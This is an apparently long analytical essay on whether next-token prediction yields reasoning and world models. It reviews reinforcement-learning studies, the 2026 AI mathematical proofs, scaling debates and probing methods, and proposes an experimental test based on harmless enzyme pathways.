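Starting from a single base model makes it easier to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of scale. In January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its base model DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The model's answers also became much longer during training, so it did more computation per problem.

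### How rewards change a predictor

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, explains that both kinds of training make some tokens more likely. Prediction training does this for the tokens of existing text, and reinforcement learning for the tokens of the model's own high-scoring answers. A common form of the reinforcement learning update is

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that raises ln *p*

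Here *p* is the probability the model gave its whole answer. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75, so its tokens become more likely. Each wrong attempt gets −0.25, so its tokens become less likely.

A perfect predictor reproduces how often each continuation occurs, including the mistakes, while a reward-trained model does best by always giving the answer with the highest score. McGoldrick compares this to the difference between a chess program that predicts a grandmaster's next move and one that has explored every possible game and chooses the move most likely to win. Adam Karvonen's chess network was a predictor, and it played weakly when the earlier moves looked like those of weak players.

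Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy substantially without teaching it any new method. Suppose a base model uses algebra on 20% of attempts and is right 80% of the time when it does. On the other attempts it guesses from the look of the problem and is right 10% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 24%. If training raises the share of attempts that use algebra to 95%, accuracy rises to 76.5%, although the model is no better at algebra. Even without that training, at least one of ten attempts by the base model would be right 94% of the time.

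Reinforcement learning can build abilities that the base model would almost never show. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reward. If easier problems involve the same steps, training on them might raise the model's success rate on each step to 80%. It would then complete the full solution about 11% of the time.

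### Creating reasoning or drawing it out

Pachocki has said that reasoning models build on a model that learned from prediction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*. Researchers have tested the stronger idea that the base model can already reason as well as its reward-trained version but does so less often.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt reached the right answer. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts each, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights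 was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

Given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With the same number of attempts, its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the model better at using what it already knew but did not add to that knowledge.

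This test favors base models. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only attempts whose reasoning another model judged correct. On that measure, the reward-trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew.

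In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues got base models to reason better without changing their weights. They looked for recurring kinds of step in the output of reasoning models, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction to add to the base model's activations, and they added it at the points where a reasoning model would take that kind of step. In the best case, this closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with changes at only 12% of tokens. The base model could therefore already carry out the steps, but it needed the reasoning model to signal when to take them, and deciding that is part of reasoning too. The tests, GSM8K and MATH500, were also fairly easy.

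Aayush Karan and Yilun Du used only the base model's own probabilities. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescaled so that the total was 1. For example, three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up with 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Since nobody can list every possible answer, a program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the changes that make the whole more probable. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math, which has 7 billion weights.

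| | Base model, ordinary sampling | Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The base model came close to the model trained with reinforcement learning even on mathematics problems, which that training had used. The sampling method needed no rewards or correct answers, but it generated about nine times as many tokens.

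Part of this hidden ability may be memory. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of questions from MATH500, and the models reproduced the rest of the question more than half the time. On a newer set of problems, they reproduced none. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Random rewards did little for other model families. Qwen models are therefore a poor basis for general conclusions, but much of the dispute relies on results from them.

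Other replies rely on longer or more carefully designed training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed at on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, so it was not a base model.

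Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided memorised problems by inventing functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They first taught a Llama model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model's accuracy on unpractised problems with three functions rose from near zero to about 30%, and it reached about 15% with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect. The rewards taught the model a general way to combine steps it knew, much as Detkov and Thomson's networks generalised only when training made them combine steps.

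These experiments suggest that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make a model choose its better methods more often, while training on increasingly difficult problems can extend what it can do. Each model began with knowledge from prediction, which fits the weak form of the claim. The models had at most a few tens of billions of weights, and companies give their leading models far more reinforcement learning, so the results can't show how much of o3's or GPT-6 Astra's ability was latent.

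### The proofs of 2026

The most impressive reasoning by AI systems so far has been in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

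No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to retrieve, so what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval" can't account for the result unless the term includes combining known ideas into long new arguments, which mathematicians would call reasoning. Anyone who argues that systems built on next-token prediction can't reason now has to explain these proofs.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about where the reasoning comes from. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The timing suggests that better prediction helped, but newer systems usually also have more reinforcement learning and more time to work on each problem, which could explain the timing too. People contributed as well. Alpöge has described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me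 near the finish line".

A proof checker also allows a less reliable model to succeed. If a model finds a valid proof in one of every thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts will include at least one valid proof 95% of the time, and the checker will identify it. The best of many attempts, which Yue and colleagues measured, then matters more than the typical one. A checker can also supply exact rewards for as many practice problems as a laboratory can generate.

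Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress on long software tasks probably comes from code interpreters, verification and the programs that manage a model's work, and less from scaling. Tools can't be the whole explanation, because the loss of OpenAI's base models, which doesn't depend on tools, also fell sharply in 2026. But it is unclear how much tools and better base models each contributed to any particular result.

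Biochemistry has no equivalent of Lean. The only reliable check on most predictions about molecules is an experiment, which can take days and cost a lot. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts is therefore of little use to a biochemist, and producing rewards for reinforcement learning requires the same slow experiments. A biochemical system has to rely more on what its base model learned, or on simulators that may be wrong. Success in mathematics doesn't show that the same methods will work as well in biochemistry.

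### Is scaling enough?

People often mean different things by "scaling", but in this dispute it usually means more text, weights and computation. The loss can also fall because of better data or training methods. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against computation.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better text collections and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. The newer text collections made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used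 10¹⁹ operations, while Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. The relative contributions of data and recipes could be different in much larger runs.

Other evidence suggests that computation alone doesn't explain the recent progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, but Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence from the public report.

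Ilya Sutskever, once among the most prominent advocates of scaling, has become more cautious. In late 2024, he said that prediction training as developers knew it was coming to an end because they had run out of internet data, according to Lee in *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. He later described 2020 to 2025 as "the age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. OpenAI's curve is compatible with his view, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Pachocki attributes the steep fall that followed to research as well as computing power. But the fall also shows that prediction training had not reached its limit.

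Yann LeCun has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He objects to the training target and the kind of data, so a lower loss on text doesn't answer his objection. Transformer points out that language models have been trained on a great deal of text about driving and still can't drive a car. His alternative, JEPA, would learn from observations and actions instead. The proofs of 2026 are evidence that language models can reason about abstract problems, but they aren't evidence against his concerns about physical ones.

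Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Advocates of scaling often cite this argument, but Sutton doesn't think language models are the best example of it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he said that they learn from human knowledge and predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

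Reinforcement learning on language models partly answers Sutton's objection, because a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But those results usually come from a test, a grader or a proof checker, and seldom from the physical world. GPT-5's automated laboratory was closer to what Sutton has in mind, because it measured tens of thousands of mixtures. However, those measurements entered GPT-5's context and did not train its weights, so another copy of the model would have started without them.

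## How could the claim be tested?

Most of the evidence on next-token prediction concerns representation, planning or scale in separate systems. A direct test would examine all three in the same base models. It would need a standard for deciding whether a model has a world model, and controls to catch results that look stronger than they are.

### Criteria for a world model

Li and colleagues, who defined a world model as a non-trivial representation of the current state, also set out what makes one non-trivial. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to read the state from the network's activations. They then add three conditions:

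- The world model is learned if no equally simple function can read the same state from the network's input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read the state from the network's output.
- It is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output as the new state predicts.

The counter on the three-by-three board fails the first condition. Its column is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and its row is the number of moves up minus the number down. Its position is therefore a weighted sum of the raw moves, so finding that position in a network's activations with a linear probe is little evidence of what the network learned. Othello is a better test, because no simple sum of the moves gives the state of the board.

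Measurements over time can mislead in the same way. Floris Takens proved that enough successive readings of one quantity usually contain a distorted copy of the system's complete state. If three concentrations determine how a reaction develops, seven readings of one of them are generally enough. A network that receives those readings already has the other two concentrations in its input, in distorted form. Li and colleagues think the map of the world in Llama 2 may not count as learned either, for the same reason.

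They expect a general-purpose language model to have at most "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input and not others. They also accept approximate matches, so a network can meet the definition and still rely partly on shortcuts. The definition covers only states, so a test of planning must check for more than the definition requires.

### A match that the model uses

Philosophers who study mental representation use a similar pair of conditions, structural match and exploitation. A structural match exists when relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that such matches are too easy to find, and that a match helps determine what a system represents only if the system exploits, or uses, it.

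Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to language models and sets two conditions for a system to count as using a match between its internal relations and relations in the world. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the match must help to explain why the system succeeds. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so someone could pair their hues with almost any ordered list of things, but this match fails the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this match fails the second condition because it would not explain how the frog catches flies.

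A base model succeeds when it gives high probability to the text that people write. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news hardly spreads. A base model that still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has predicted well, although the answer is false. Training with human feedback changes the standard, because raters reward answers partly for being true.

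It is hard to tell a model of the world from a model of word statistics, since the two usually make the same predictions. Williams proposes testing cases where they differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but texts may well mention Australia more often with Sydney. Researchers could shift a base model's activations towards the real relation between countries and capitals, or towards the pattern of which names occur together, and see which change improves its predictions of text more.

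Chen and colleagues ran part of this test in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from two language models, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that Chen's group scored the answers against geography, although neither model had been trained with human feedback, and that they did not try the same edit on word statistics. Beckmann and colleagues argue that their taxi network meets both philosophical conditions, because it encodes the streets and edits to its position change its turns.

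### What a capable agent must contain

A world model can also be inferred from what a system is able to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about agents, meaning systems that receive a goal and choose actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine in these steps, or find an engineer". The theorem covers any agent whose chance of reaching each goal of up to *n* sub-goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is limited by

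|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value for goals of up to 101 sub-goals, and within 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001. This error limit is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit at 101 sub-goals is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent has to perform it ten times. Before starting, it chooses whether to aim for at most *r* successes or for more than *r*. When *r* is 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, so a good agent aims for more. When *r* is 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the action succeeds about three times in ten, without watching any attempts.

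The theorem's strict assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the complete state and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, and to environments that agents see only in part. It still requires every state to be reachable, and biochemistry does not meet this requirement because nobody can revive a dead cell or recover a reagent that has reacted.

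Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The team could still recover the rules of a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The average error was small, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about next-token prediction, because it assumes an agent that already succeeds. If a base model could reach varied, long-range goals in biochemistry, it would have to contain a good model of biochemistry, but the theorem gives no reason to expect prediction to produce such an agent. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without containing any model of its environment. So even consistent success at one-step questions is weak evidence of an internal model.

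The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the rules, but it doesn't show how the agent works. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the agent uses the rules to plan. A long table of correct first moves would also satisfy the theorem, although Li and colleagues would not call it a world model.

### Controls for probes, edits and questions

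Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether an enzyme is blocked, and is right 90% of the time. If the same kind of probe is right 85% of the time on randomly assigned labels, it must be good at memorising, so the 90% is weak evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this comparison using probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. The table shows three of their probes on the same language model.

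| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One extra layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One extra layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes score almost the same on real labels, and only the random labels separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, as the way to judge a probe. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method reached 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it reflected the model well. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

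A good control also has to test for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations from a chain of thought will help a model answer directly. Activations from earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only which step an activation came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same step, and all 50 probes beat this control. The equivalent for enzymes would be to shuffle labels among questions about the same enzyme.

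A second useful comparison is with an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues read the coordinates of Manhattan's intersections from their taxi network with an R² of 0.988, but an untrained network of the same design gave about 0.53.

Researchers should compare an intervention with a random edit of the same size, because any large enough change can disrupt a network and alter its output, whether or not it touches the supposed representation. They should also choose the strength of the edit using examples separate from the test set. When Beckmann and colleagues varied how strongly they removed the taxi's old position and added the new one, the success rate ranged from 49% to 93%.

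Richens and colleagues warn that intervention evidence can be circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit already assumes that the agent has a causal model. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating beforehand which predictions the edit should change and which it should not, so that the results can contradict them.

Questions about behaviour should be tested on material created after the training data ends. A late publication date is not enough, because a new paper may report results that its authors posted or presented years earlier. Unpublished measurements are safer. Researchers could also use Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe to check which state a model relies on in new tasks.

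### A test with enzyme pathways

The claim could be tested on enzyme pathways, which are chains of reactions in which each enzyme turns one compound into the next. Their rules are simple enough to state, their results can be measured, and many of them make harmless products such as vitamins, flavourings and food colours.

1. Researchers train base models of four sizes on the same text, all of it from before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first widely used reasoning model. Later text contains a lot of writing by models trained with reinforcement learning, from which a base model could pick up their reasoning. They also train a twin of one model without any biochemical text, and apply the same reinforcement learning to copies of all of them.
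2. They choose 40 pathways of 20 enzymes each whose behaviour nobody has published. Each description comes in two versions, one with the real names of the enzymes and one with neutral names and a statement of what each enzyme does.
3. They ask what happens under altered conditions. Each question takes the form of an unfinished laboratory report, after several accurate ones, so that the true result is also the likeliest continuation. The score is the probability that the model gives to the correct word in a single pass.
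4. They train probes to read a state that the text doesn't mention, such as whether a compound is building up, and then edit it.
5. They ask the models to plan by choosing which enzymes to increase for a given goal.

The altered conditions should distinguish a model of the pathway from a rule of thumb. For example, in a short one-way pathway, enzyme 1 turns compound A into B, enzyme 2 turns B into C, and enzyme 3 turns C into D. If D blocks enzyme 1, adding D to the tube slows the production of B; otherwise, B is unaffected. Descriptions of these two cases differ by a single fact, so a model that goes by the question's general wording will give the same answer to both. Half of the questions should state whether D blocks enzyme 1, and half should leave this out. If a model succeeds only when the prompt includes this fact, it can reason about pathways but doesn't know this one.

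Some questions should describe the same state in different ways, as the compression test did with taxi routes. Removing enzyme 2 and blocking it completely both stop the production of C, so the model should make the same predictions about C and D in both cases.

Answering questions about changed rules may also require more knowledge than reaching new goals. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They show that reaching new goals in an unchanged environment requires strictly less knowledge.

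For the intervention, suppose the activations indicate that B is building up because enzyme 2 has stopped. Researchers edit them to indicate that enzyme 2 is working. The model should then predict more C and D, and its predictions about an unrelated pathway in the same report should stay the same. A random edit of the same size should not reliably do either. Researchers could also apply Williams's comparison by pushing the activations towards the measured relations between enzymes or towards the pattern of which enzymes papers mention together, and checking which helps the model predict real reports.

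### The planning baseline

In the planning task, the model may double the amounts of two of the 20 enzymes, and one of the 190 possible pairs gives the highest yield. If the model may try ten pairs, a program that picks ten different pairs at random has a 10/190, or 5.3%, chance of finding the best one. Over 40 pathways, the program would succeed about twice on average. It would succeed six or more times in fewer than one test in fifty, so a model that solves six pathways is doing better than chance.

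Beating chance is a low standard, though. A rule that always picks the enzymes that mattered most in other pathways might solve eight of the 40 without representing any pathway. Suppose the model solves 12, including four that the rule also solves. That leaves eight that only the model solves and four that only the rule solves. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the model would occur 19% of the time. With 160 pathways and the same proportions, it would occur less than 2% of the time. A test with 40 pathways can therefore show that the model beats chance, but it is too small to detect a modest lead over a good shortcut.

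The test should also set several goals for each pathway, such as the highest yield, the least waste or the lowest cost. Under the theorem about agents, only success at varied goals implies a model of the environment. A system that only knows which enzymes usually matter would tend to choose the same pair whatever the goal.

Ten tries in one batch test the model's existing knowledge, and running them in sequence also tests whether it learns from results. Sequential tests should include an ordinary statistical optimiser and a run with shuffled results as controls, as in the study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu.

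### Which results would support which view

| | Strong claim | Weak claim | Shortcut view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models on altered conditions | Beat the rule of thumb, by more at larger sizes | Beat the rule of thumb | Fall to the rule of thumb when one fact changes |
| Edits to the represented state | Change predictions as the pathway requires | Change predictions as the pathway requires | Do no better than random edits |
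| Planning by the largest base model | About as good as its copy with reinforcement learning | Clearly worse than that copy | No better than the rule of thumb |
| Planning by the twin without biochemical text, after reinforcement learning | Poor | Poor | About as good as the others |

The weak claim depends most on the last row. If reinforcement learning made the twin as good a planner as the others, prediction on biochemical text would have contributed little, and the other three rows can't rule out that possibility.

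Failures would be harder to interpret than successes. Supporters of the strong claim can always blame the prompt when a base model fails, so researchers would have to agree beforehand on how many examples, attempts and written steps each model gets. An edit might also fail because researchers looked for the wrong form of the representation, as they did when they labelled Othello discs black and white.

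The phrase "at sufficient scale" makes the claim hard to disprove, since a larger model might succeed where the largest one tested failed. Supporters could make the claim testable by using the scores of three smaller models to predict the score of a fourth, larger one before anyone measures it.

### Obstacles

Scoring the test requires knowing the best pair in each pathway. Testing all 190 pairs in 40 pathways takes 7,600 mixtures, or 22,800 if the laboratory measures each three times. This is feasible, because the automated laboratory that worked with GPT-5 tested almost 30,000 mixtures in six months, but it would cost far more than an ordinary benchmark. Even then, the best pair may be uncertain. If the true yields of the two best pairs are 3.0 and 2.9 and each measurement has a typical error of 5%, the averages of three measurements will put them in the wrong order about one time in five.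 Counting near-ties as correct solves this but raises the success rate of random choice. If three pairs count, random choice succeeds in 15% of pathways, or six of the 40.

Questions about simulated pathways would have exact answers and cost almost nothing to produce. However, a simulation contains only the rules its designers wrote down, so it can test whether a model reasons with stated rules but not whether the model has learned how real enzymes behave.

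Researchers can't easily rule out that a model saw the test material during training. Few companies publish their training text, so outsiders can't search it for a pathway used in a test, a close relative of that pathway, or a database entry that lists it under another name. Questions based on unpublished measurements avoid this problem the first time researchers use them. But once a company's servers have processed the questions, researchers can't be sure that the next model hasn't trained on them.

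The largest obstacle is access to the models. Probes and edits require a model's weights, and leading companies rarely release the base models behind their strongest systems. Researchers can run the whole test on open base models, but these are smaller or older, so a failure there would be weak evidence about the largest ones. A company could run the test itself, using questions and scoring rules that outsiders fixed in advance. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data suggests that some outside checking of this kind is possible.
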